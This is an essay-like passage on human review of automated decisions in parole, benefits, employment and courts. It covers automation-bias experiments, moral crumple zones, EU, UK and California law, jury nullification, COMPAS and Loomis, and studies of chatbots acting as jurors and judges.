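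Overriding the system can be riskier for a board member than agreeing with it. Suppose she thinks Marsh should go home despite his score of 27%. If she releases him and the police arrest him again, people will ask why she ignored the warning, but if she keeps him in prison, nobody will know whether he would have been harmless. Overriding gives her roughly a 27% chance of a public mistake and agreeing gives her none, whichever decision is better for Marsh. Managers can add to this pressure, as UnitedHealth's allegedly did by telling employees to stay within 1% of an algorithm's projections.

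She may also lack the information she needs to disagree. The Dutch officials who checked benefit applications did not know why the model had selected particular ones. Explanations may not solve this. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of earlier research, reports that detailed explanations can overload busy people and make them more likely to accept the system's recommendations. Explanations also can't reveal what the system left out, such as Marsh's job offer.

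### A robot that disagreed at random

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested how readily people defer to a machine whose advice is worthless. Participants in a simulated drone mission saw eight aerial pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, four marked with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how confident they were.

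A robot then agreed or disagreed with her. It had told her that it could make mistakes and that the final decision was hers. It had also claimed that it could analyse the pictures, but it disagreed in half of the 12 rounds, whether or not she was right. She then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile. Before the simulation, the researchers had shown participants pictures of children and of drone strike damage. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct.

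| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 undergraduates | 423 Americans online |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about firing when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants kept their answer about 98% of the time. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the second experiment, people changed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed by text.

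In the second experiment, people ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin. Their initial judgments were usually right and the robot disagreed at random, so it was usually wrong when it disagreed. The more often people gave in, the further their accuracy fell.

Their behaviour was less foolish than it sounds. Someone who is right 72% of the time should switch when an independent observer disagrees with her if she thinks the observer is right more often than she is. Participants in the second experiment did rate the robot as more capable than themselves. Their mistake was to overrate it, but they had only its own description to go on and little chance of discovering the error. Two observers who were right 72% and 80% of the time would disagree in about four of 12 rounds on average, and in six or more rounds about a quarter of the time, so six disagreements did not prove that the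 robot was guessing. A parole board is in much the same position if it never learns which of the prisoners it detained were harmless.

The experiment has limits. Its participants were students and online volunteers, and the researchers say the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. The task also tested memory, so participants deferred to the robot about which symbol they had seen, not about whether killing was justified. People may be more resistant to moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical decisions in a military setting, participants often questioned the machine's moral understanding, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the robot said they had followed it blindly, though people who defer to a machine may not notice they are doing so.

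A person can reject a machine's moral advice and still let it make the moral decision, if she accepts its factual claims and then applies a fixed rule. Once participants had accepted that the people on the ground were enemies, the rules of the exercise required them to fire. A board member who would never ask a computer whether Marsh deserves his freedom may accept that he is a 27% risk, and then refuse to release him because the cut-off is 20%.

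Professionals also follow wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half received only correct advice and scored about 85%. The other half received advice with deliberate errors in three cases and scored about 73%. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, which did not fully protect them. The trial was small, and doctors with real patients might check more carefully, but they might also be short of time because other patients were waiting.

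### The person who takes the blame

A person who signs off on a decision without much control over the result can still get the blame for it. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls this role a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human nearest an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation that runs it.

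One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the probes that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude at night. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, and they never recovered from the stall. Much of the press coverage was about the pilots' mistakes, which Elish does not deny. But automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and then returned control to them when it could no longer function.

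A board member could end up in a similar position. If Marsh's score counts one arrest twice and she approves "detain" as a result, the department can truthfully say that she signed the decision. She may lose her job over a fault she had six minutes to find, without access to the databases. She may also feel guilty for years, even though better-informed people chose the system, the cut-off and the size of her caseload. Susienka quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who describes such supervisors as "largely totemic humans whose central role becomes soaking up fault".

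Blaming her does Marsh little good either. If the department treats the mistake as hers, it has less reason to look for the double count, and other prisoners will stay in prison because of that error. Marsh also gets an apology from someone who could not have prevented the mistake and hears nothing from the people who could have. Relatives of the people who died on flight 447 waited until October 2022 for the criminal trial of Air France and Airbus to begin.

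Not everyone who signs is a scapegoat, though. A board member who has an hour for each file and can see how the score was calculated, but approves the file without reading it, has failed in her duty. How much blame she deserves depends on how much she could have done. If the person signing had no real control, the signature doesn't close the responsibility gap and only makes it easier to find someone to accuse.

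### Arguments about a right to a human decision

The philosopher John Tasioulas argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) that people reasonably care how an institution reaches a decision, as well as whether the decision is correct. Someone who may have cancer mainly wants the right diagnosis, but a defendant awaiting sentence also has an interest in being judged by a fellow human who can take responsibility for the sentence. Susienka cites Tasioulas to support a right to a human decision, which she bases on the recognition respect that a decision-maker owes the affected person.

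She doubts that human sign-off would satisfy this right. She expects officials who can override a system to do so rarely, because of psychological pressure and because frequent overrides would undo the savings that justified buying it. She also thinks that supervising a system puts more distance between the decision-maker and the person affected.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq is more sceptical. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he considers four grounds for such a right: that human decisions are more accurate, that people have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons, that the state should reason about each case individually, and that machine decisions have harmful side effects on others. He concludes that none justifies a general right. (Susienka lists him among advocates of the right, but his conclusion is nearly the opposite.) He would usually prefer a right to "a well-calibrated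 machine decision" that people could enforce in court, which he thinks would deal better with unfair procedures, invasions of privacy and discrimination.

Huq's alternative would have advantages for Marsh. An expert could test whether the system counts arrests twice, and a court could order the department to correct it. Nobody can test in a comparable way whether a board member gave Marsh her full attention.

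But statistical calibration is not enough. If police rearrest 30% of released prisoners, a system that gives every prisoner a score of 30% is perfectly calibrated but useless. Even a precise and well-calibrated score can't show that 20% is the right cut-off. Huq's right also doesn't ensure that anyone will answer to Marsh for the decision, as Tasioulas and Susienka think someone should. Huq has a strong case against the claim that human decisions are generally better, but Tasioulas and Susienka's argument doesn't rest on that claim.

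The choice between these rights matters less if institutions can honor both poorly. A department can skip testing the system because a board member signs the decision, while the board member skips reading the file because they rely on the system. Marsh would then get neither a person's attention nor a reliable machine. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect, and that the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems.

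### What the law requires of the person who signs

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to a legal right to a human decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. Exceptions apply for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a specific law permits.

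European data protection authorities hold that a decision can be "solely" automated even if a person has handled the file. Otherwise, a signature would take almost any decision outside the article. For a decision to count as more than solely automated, their guidelines require meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change it. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view when Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic role, so the decisions still counted as automated.

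The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A signature from the lender's staff is therefore not enough to show that the decision wasn't automated. By the same reasoning, Marsh's 27% would be an automated decision if the board nearly always followed it. (The GDPR would not cover his case even in Europe, because a separate directive deals with criminal justice.) But a person who complains needs evidence of how the lender uses its scores, and the lender holds most of it.

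Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include many used for credit, hiring and public benefits. Companies must design these systems so that supervisors can understand the systems' limits, watch for automation bias, reject the output and stop the system. Another article requires the organisations that use the systems to choose supervisors with the right competence, training and authority. A signature alone would not satisfy these duties. But a company can provide an override button and a warning about automation bias, and the Act has no rule on how often supervisors should override the system.

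These duties were due to start applying in August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in the National Law Review, an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI that forms part of products such as medical devices. Until the duties apply, anyone in the EU who suspects that an official merely signed off on an automated decision has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

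Britain has moved away from the European rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", so an unthinking signature would not count. But organisations may now automate most important decisions, provided they tell people about them and let them object, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Stricter limits remain for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Most people therefore have, in effect, a right to a human decision only on request, which does little for those who never ask. In the UnitedHealth litigation, the plaintiffs say that only about 0.2% of members appeal a denial.

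The newest rule is California's Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). From July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026) explains that if an employer relies "primarily" on such a system, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer must also tell the worker that it relied on a system, that a person confirmed the output, and whom to contact about it. The worker can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used.

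This law requires the reviewer to find support for the decision, so a signature alone would not satisfy it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives the example of software that reads timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. If the reviewer learns from the file that the employee is on protected leave, the employer can't use the software's output to dismiss her.

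But the reviewer may rely on the same data as the system. Suppose an electronic door records a warehouse worker as absent whenever she comes in through the loading bay. A reviewer who checks only the door's records will miss the mistake, which asking her supervisor would reveal. An earlier draft of the law would have required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation", according to the California Legislature's summary. The final law is weaker on this point, and an employer can avoid the duty to corroborate by claiming that it relied mainly on a manager's opinion.

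Enforcement may also be weak. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says a violation may bring a $500 penalty, though the state's labor commissioner can also seek a worker's reinstatement. Workers can't sue under the law themselves, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). They depend on the commissioner, the attorney general or a local prosecutor to act. Even so, the requirement to tell workers matters, because a person who doesn't know a system flagged her can't point out its mistakes.

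### Judging before seeing the recommendation

All these laws largely leave it to institutions to make review work. Board members could write down their own verdict before they see the system's, which might also keep them in practice. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues tested this approach in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024) by having volunteers judge whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI. Wrong advice made the volunteers less accurate, especially when they saw it before making their own judgment.

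That is encouraging, but Holbrook's participants also answered first and still changed most of their answers when the robot's differed. Another study suggests that answering first makes people more independent without making them better at spotting errors. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the tool. Answering first did not lengthen the work, which removes one of the usual objections.

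Even if this method doesn't make the board more accurate, somebody will have thought about Marsh before the score appears, which on Susienka's account matters in itself. The department could also show members the score only when they ask for it. Holbrook and colleagues suggest this for life-or-death decisions, partly because designs that made people think first reduced their overreliance on AI in an experiment about planning healthy meals.

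### Written reasons and protected time

Having to account for a decision can make people more careful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that participants in simulated flights showed less automation bias when they knew they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Requiring written reasons is one way to make people expect to answer for a decision, and Marsh could use those reasons to challenge it.

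The form has to require reasons for agreeing with the system as well as for disagreeing. If a parole board member must write a page to override "detain" but only click to accept it, the department has made agreement the easier choice. Even when the form requires reasons for both, she may copy the same paragraph into every file or have a chatbot write it. The department could check her reasoning by asking her about a few of her decisions in person a week later. No experiment has shown that written reasons make parole decisions fairer.

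More time should help too, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Rastogi and colleagues found that people who had longer to decide were less likely to stay anchored to an AI's wrong suggestion. But time alone is not enough. Holbrook's participants could look at the final picture for as long as they liked, but they had already forgotten or missed the symbol, and looking longer could not bring it back. A board member needs time to gather information that isn't on the screen, for example by calling the employer who offered Marsh a job.

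Reading every file properly takes a lot of staff time. If each takes 20 minutes, 40 files take more than 13 hours, so a board that now gets through them in one member's four-hour morning would need three or four members. Nobody has established how many recommendations one person can review well. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, raise the same question about experts who supervise AI agents, and note that the answer depends on the task and on how many errors are acceptable.

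### Freedom to override

Some professionals do catch a system's mistakes when they have the freedom and information to do so. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls about child abuse used a risk score that was sometimes wrong because of a technical fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They could draw on other information about the family, including what the caller had told them, which participants in most experiments cannot do.

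Freedom to override can also make decisions worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated that 90% of the American bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% did better, apparently because they made more use of relevant information that the algorithm didn't have. And a rule that allows overrides won't necessarily lead junior staff to disagree with the system. Tomašev and colleagues note that people with less experience or authority often keep quiet about their concerns when the gap between them and the person in charge is large. A system that a whole department treats as the expert could have the same effect.

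When a decision turns out badly, the department should ask if it was reasonable given the information available at the time, regardless of whether the member overrode the system or agreed with it. Otherwise a member will face an inquiry for releasing Marsh but never for detaining him.

### Audits of override rates

A department can easily count how often its board members override the system. If a member has approved 5,000 recommendations in a row, she probably isn't reviewing them. But the override rate is a poor measure of the quality of her decisions. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and two members each override 60, or 6%. One overrides exactly the wrong ones, so every final decision is right. The other chooses at random. She can expect to catch about four errors and reverse about 56 correct recommendations, which leaves roughly 113 wrong decisions, almost twice as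 many as if she had approved everything.

A target for overrides would therefore be a mistake. Members could meet it by picking cases that carry little risk for them, and managers could use the same figures to discipline people who disagree too often.

Planted errors would be more informative. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that baggage screeners see. The parole department could occasionally give members a file in which an arrest appears twice or a letter contradicts the score, then stop the case before it affects a real prisoner. This would show whether members notice factual mistakes, but not whether they weigh liberty against safety well, since people disagree about the right answer.

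Such tests become more important as systems improve, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images, like those from a baggage scanner, for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A board member may likewise catch a smaller share of a system's errors when it is wrong once in a hundred cases than when it is wrong half the time. If she misses most of the planted errors, the department has to give her fewer files and more information, or tell prisoners that the system is making the decisions.

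## Juries, judges and sentencing

A parole department can test whether mistakes get caught by planting a double-counted arrest in a file, because everyone agrees that counting an arrest twice is a mistake. Nobody can check a jury's verdict that way. Jurors in an American criminal trial don't have to explain their verdict, and prosecutors can't appeal an acquittal. These rules would be hard to defend if courts wanted only accuracy from jurors.

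### What a jury adds

Many verdicts depend on standards that the law leaves open. If a man hits an intruder with a baseball bat, the jury may have to decide whether he used reasonable force, and no evidence about the blow can settle how much force is reasonable. A system trained on past verdicts might predict what a jury would decide, but its predictions would be based on what earlier juries thought, and communities' views of what is reasonable change over time.

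Jurors can also acquit someone who plainly broke the law, which lawyers call jury nullification. The main opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976) describes how juries often did this when death was the automatic penalty for murder. Pennsylvania limited the automatic penalty to first-degree murder in 1794 and other states copied it, but jurors still refused to convict some guilty defendants. In 1838, states began to let juries choose the sentence. In 1949 a North Carolina commission reported that juries still refused "quite frequently" to convict people who they thought should not die. A machine that applied the murder statutes accurately would have convicted all of these defendants, and legislators would have had less evidence that the public found the law too harsh.

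Letting juries acquit people charged under bad laws necessarily lets them acquit for bad reasons too, and this power has protected murderers. In 1955 an all-white jury in Mississippi acquitted the two men who had killed Emmett Till, a 14-year-old Black boy. A few months later, the men described the killing to a magazine.

Designers could also allow a machine to acquit people who broke the law, as a jury can. But a jury's decision covers only one case. If the same model decided every criminal case in a state and acquitted everyone charged with possessing cannabis, the company that trained it would in effect have repealed the law.

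### Jurors who could stand trial

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the lawyers Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) give another reason to keep human juries: people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A juror who convicts Marsh of robbery lives under the same law, and another jury may one day apply it to her. In their view, this gives her decision a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes criminal justice a form of self-rule, in which citizens both judge and face judgment. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors when it has robot defendants, because a machine that can't stand trial can't take part in this self-rule.

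Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) say in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that their argument would hold even if machines produced better results in every respect.

The roles are often not very reversible in a literal sense. A retired accountant on Marsh's jury is very unlikely ever to be charged with armed robbery. For much of American history, most juries consisted only of white men, who judged women and Black people whose place they would never take. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that jurors need only be subject to the same law as the defendant, however unlikely they are to be tried. But then the people behind a machine may qualify too, since legislators who enacted a rule of "detain above 20%" would be subject to it themselves.

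Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies more generally that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves, and that a system with AI judges might achieve those ends in other ways. For example, if the aim is to stop judges from becoming a privileged class who punish everyone else, AI judges might achieve it because a machine belongs to no class, although its owners might belong to a privileged one.

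In their 2023 article, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle, and that people find it easier to show mercy when they could be in the defendant's place. *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), UConn School of Law's summary of a lecture Brennan-Marquez gave that February, makes the weaker claim that mercy will be "far harder to automate" than justice, because nobody deserves mercy and legal rules can't fully explain it. The weaker claim is easier to defend, since a department can write some grounds for mercy into its policy.

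It is also uncertain whether vulnerability makes people merciful. A juror could be robbed as easily as she could be accused of robbery, so she may sympathize more with the shopkeeper than with Marsh. A juror who grew up on Marsh's street and stayed out of trouble may be harder on him than a stranger. Role-reversibility gives Marsh a better reason to accept a verdict as coming from his equals than to expect leniency.

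### Jurors told that others would decide

Bobby Caldwell shot and killed the owner of a small Mississippi grocery store while robbing it. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), his lawyers told the jurors about his youth and poverty and said his life was in their hands. The prosecutor called this unfair, because the state supreme court would automatically review a death sentence. He told the jurors, "your decision is not the final decision", and the trial judge agreed in front of them. The jury sentenced Caldwell to death. The state supreme court then split four to four, which left the sentence in place.

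The US Supreme Court overturned Caldwell's death sentence by five votes to three. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that a death sentence can't stand if the state has led the jurors to believe that responsibility for it lies elsewhere. Appeal judges in Mississippi presumed the jury was right and worked from a written record, without seeing the defendant. If the jurors also relied on the appeal judges, Caldwell could have been executed without anyone having decided that he should be. Marshall added that jurors facing such an uncomfortable choice would be drawn to the idea that someone else was making it.

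The appeal court would review a death sentence but not a life sentence, so jurors who wanted to pass the decision on could do so only by choosing death. The same reasoning applies to automated systems, because a person who wants to avoid blame may choose whichever option lets them share responsibility with someone or something else. In Albright's Kentucky study, recommendations seemed to protect judges from blame, and lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

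The ruling covers only misleading statements to jurors in death penalty cases. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, whose vote the majority needed, wrote separately that the Constitution does not forbid giving jurors accurate information about later review. A court that truthfully told jurors an algorithm would check their sentence might therefore comply with *Caldwell*, even if the jurors took their task less seriously as a result.

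The justices had no measurement of how the prosecutor's words affected Caldwell's jury, and set aside his sentence because they could not say the words had no effect. Law professor Hoffmann later presented evidence that jurors in death penalty cases misunderstand their responsibility for the sentence, but cautioned that it did not show how this affects their decisions. The delegation experiments make Marshall's concern more plausible, though their participants did not have to decide whether someone should die.

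### The lookout in the car

*Woodson* concerned a law that left jurors no choice of sentence. In June 1974, four men robbed a convenience store in North Carolina. According to the prosecution's evidence, James Woodson had been drinking heavily, and Luby Waxton hit him and threatened to kill him to make him come along. Woodson waited in the car as a lookout while Waxton shot the cashier dead. The other two men pleaded guilty to lesser offences and testified for the prosecution. Woodson refused to plead guilty to anything, saying Waxton had coerced him. Under state law, a killing during a robbery was first-degree murder, for which death was the only sentence, so Woodson and Waxton both received death sentences.

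The Supreme Court overturned both death sentences by five votes to four. Three of the five justices in the majority signed the main opinion. The other two, Brennan and Marshall, did not, because they thought the death penalty was always unconstitutional. The three wrote that American society had rejected automatic death sentences. They also thought that the law hid the jury's discretion, since jurors would still acquit some murderers to spare them from execution. Finally, they objected that nobody had considered each man's character, record and part in the crime, and that the law treated offenders as "members of a faceless, undifferentiated mass".

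Marsh could say something similar about the 20% rule. A risk score uses more facts than the North Carolina law did, but the extra facts don't help if the score leaves out those in a person's favour, such as the threats against Woodson. A language model that read the whole trial record could take those threats into account. *Woodson* therefore counts against a machine only if the machine ignores the individual.

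It would not help Marsh in court. The three justices said that sentencing people as individuals is usually a matter of good policy, and that the Constitution requires it only for death sentences. Justice William Rehnquist, who dissented, objected that a defendant convicted on the same evidence would now escape a death sentence in North Carolina but have it upheld in Georgia. This objection is serious because judging people individually tends to produce unequal sentences, and consistency is one of the main things automated systems offer.

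### Three chatbots as jurors

UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes a mock trial at the University of North Carolina on 24 October 2025 in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acted as the jury. Henry Justus, a Black 17-year-old, was accused of helping another student rob a white 15-year-old boy. The victim testified that Justus had stood behind him with a menacing stare while the other student demanded money. Justus said that he never moved towards the boy and knew nothing about a robbery. Law students argued the case live while the organisers fed the models a text version.

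ChatGPT's first response leaned towards conviction because the victim had identified Justus immediately and consistently. Claude's favoured acquittal, and Grok's was undecided. After several rounds of discussion, all three voted not guilty because the prosecution had not proved that Justus shared the robber's intent. The law professor Joseph Kennedy had based the trial on the case of a boy he once defended in juvenile court. The judge in that case quickly convicted the boy, and an appeal court upheld the conviction.

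This contrast doesn't show that the machines were right. Nobody knows for certain what the real boy intended, and Kennedy, who wrote the fictional version, had been his lawyer. The models also read a transcript of students acting, while the real judge watched the witnesses. No human jury heard the same performance, so the different result may come from the script. The three matching votes weren't independent either, because each model had read the others' arguments.

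The trial shows that chatbots can apply a rule about accomplices to conflicting testimony and change their position after discussion. To learn whether chatbots are fairer than people, researchers would need to run the same transcript hundreds of times, swap the races of the two boys in half the runs, and give the same versions to human mock juries.

The philosopher Matthew Kotzen noticed that models gave a confidence of about 0.55 when their answer was "undecided". If that figure was the probability of guilt, the correct vote was to acquit, because 55% is far below proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts don't ask human jurors for a number, so a juror could make the same mistake without anyone noticing.

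Another panel member, the law professor Eisha Jain, said that jurors should think about how they made judgments when they were 15. She doubted that the models' output would ever address why a case like this was in a criminal court. Kennedy also thinks that AI should not replace jurors, because people want and need other people to judge them when their liberty is at stake. But he pointed out that most defendants accept a plea bargain and never get a jury trial, so for them the alternative to a machine trial would be no trial.

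### COMPAS and the dispute over its errors

Judges have more experience than jurors with automated advice. COMPAS, the best-known American risk-assessment program, uses a defendant's criminal record and his answers to a questionnaire about matters such as his friends, work and drug use. It compares him with a reference group and rates his risk from 1 to 10, where 10 puts him in the riskiest tenth of that group. Its owner, now called Equivant, keeps the formula secret.

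In 2016 ProPublica examined the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of the Black defendants and about 23% of the white defendants as medium or high risk. The company that developed COMPAS replied that people with the same score were about equally likely to be arrested again, whatever their race.

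Both claims can be true. Suppose a program labels some people "high risk" in each of two groups of 1,000, and police later arrest 500 people from the first group and 300 from the second.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Later arrested | 500 of 1,000 | 300 of 1,000 |
| Labelled high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Share of those labelled who were later arrested | 300 of 500 (60%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
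| Share of those never arrested who had the label | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

The label means the same thing in both groups, and the program labels 60% of the people who will be arrested in each. But someone who won't be arrested is more than twice as likely to get the label in Group A. In 2016 and 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova and a team that included Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that if two groups have different arrest rates, no imperfect program can give its label the same meaning in both and also make each kind of error equally often in both groups, so somebody has to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

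Even the company's kind of fairness depends on how the police behave. If they arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a score that predicts arrests equally well for everyone will overstate how often Black people offend.

Susienka goes further and writes that Black defendants received longer sentences because of COMPAS. The Broward figures don't establish that, since they compare scores with later arrests, not sentences. In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and that online volunteers who read a short description of each defendant did about as well.

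### State v. Loomis

In 2013, police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The program COMPAS rated him high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when he refused probation and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check a secret formula, that the court had sentenced him based on what other people did, and that the program improperly took account of his sex.

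The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's appeal in 2016. It held that judges may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and that they must give other reasons for the sentence. It also required a written warning to judges that the formula is secret, that the scores are based on group data, and that some studies suggest the scores overestimate the risk that minority offenders will reoffend. The sentencing judge had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

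This ruling seems hard for a judge to obey. She may use the score to help decide whether a man can live safely under supervision outside prison, but if she decides that he can't, she will probably send him to prison. She can nearly always find another reason to write down, such as his record, and neither he nor an appeal court can tell how much the score influenced her. Unlike full automation, the ruling does keep a person responsible for the sentence. But a warning is a weak safeguard, since even 20 hours of training didn't stop the doctors from following ChatGPT's mistakes.

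### Judges who depart from the score

Judges often ignore risk scores. Alabama, Idaho, Illinois and several other states use some form of risk assessment at sentencing, according to an online appendix by the economists Stevenson and Doleac. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), they studied what happened when Virginia introduced it. At first, judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The programme did not detectably improve public safety or reduce imprisonment.

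One reason was that judges were lenient with young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises a risk score, but judges have long treated it as a reason to blame someone less. A researcher who counts only reoffending would record this leniency as a mistake. But the judges may have been pursuing an aim that the score left out, in which case the score could not show that they were wrong.

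Bail judges also override algorithms' recommendations. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, an NBER paper by Angelova and colleagues, found that judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of recommendations to detain one. Most did no better than if they had chosen which recommendations to override at random. One in ten outperformed the algorithm, making decisions that were both more accurate and fairer.

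Studies of officials who defer too much and studies of judges who defer too little therefore suggest different remedies. Telling judges to trust the system more or less can't solve both problems, so a court would have to find out which judges' overrides improve decisions and what those judges noticed that others missed.

Automated recommendations can also create new unfairness when judges follow them unevenly. Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap in bail decisions between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed the recommendations more than others. Two defendants with the same score and the same recommendation may receive different bail because they came before different judges.

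### A model that sympathy did not sway

Language models can do more of a judge's work than a risk score can. Posner and Saran studied whether AI can replace human judges, and had Claude summarize their research in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). They gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given to 31 federal judges. Versions of the appeal differed in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision.

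The defendant's portrayal strongly affected the judges, although it was legally irrelevant, and precedent had no detectable effect on them. GPT-4o showed the opposite pattern, as law students had. Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make the model decide more like a judge, with little success.

Someone who wants judges to follow the law will prefer the model. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson might answer that a judge who can't be moved by a defendant's character also can't show mercy. But in their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character. If they were showing mercy, they did not say so, and the defendant they liked less had no chance to object. The experiment was small, used one invented case, and tested a model from 2024, so it can't show how current models would treat a defendant like Woodson.

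### Court rules on AI

Some judges have already issued rulings drafted with the help of AI. In 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. They later told the chairman of a Senate committee that an intern and a law clerk had used AI tools on the drafts, which were issued before the usual checks.

Interim guidance for the federal courts, issued in July 2025, advises judges not to delegate core functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. In California, a rule that took effect in September 2025 requires courts either to ban generative AI or to adopt a policy on it. Under such a policy, staff must check what the AI produces and keep confidential information out of public systems. A separate, advisory standard covers judges' own work on cases. Guidance for judges in England and Wales, updated in October 2025,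 says that they are personally responsible for anything produced in their name and does not recommend AI for legal research.

The EU's AI Act treats systems that help judges interpret facts or apply the law as high-risk, but the duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has banned systems that predict whether someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits, but it allows systems that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about criminal activity. A score that relied on past convictions and left the decision to a judge might therefore be legal.

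Most of these rules tell judges to remain responsible without checking whether they do. Judges have long signed opinions that their clerks drafted, but a judge can ask her clerk why he relied on a case, and he risks his career if he invented it.

### Jurors, judges, defendants and crime victims

Jurors would lose a rare chance to exercise public power. John Gastil and colleagues found in *The Jury and Democracy* (2010) that Americans who had seldom voted before voted more often after deliberating on a criminal jury. This finding supports Susienka's concern about citizens better than parole does, because ordinary people serve on juries. However, some jurors spend weeks looking at photographs of a murdered child and remain distressed for years. A machine could spare them this, but courts can also offer counselling and excuse people who can't cope.

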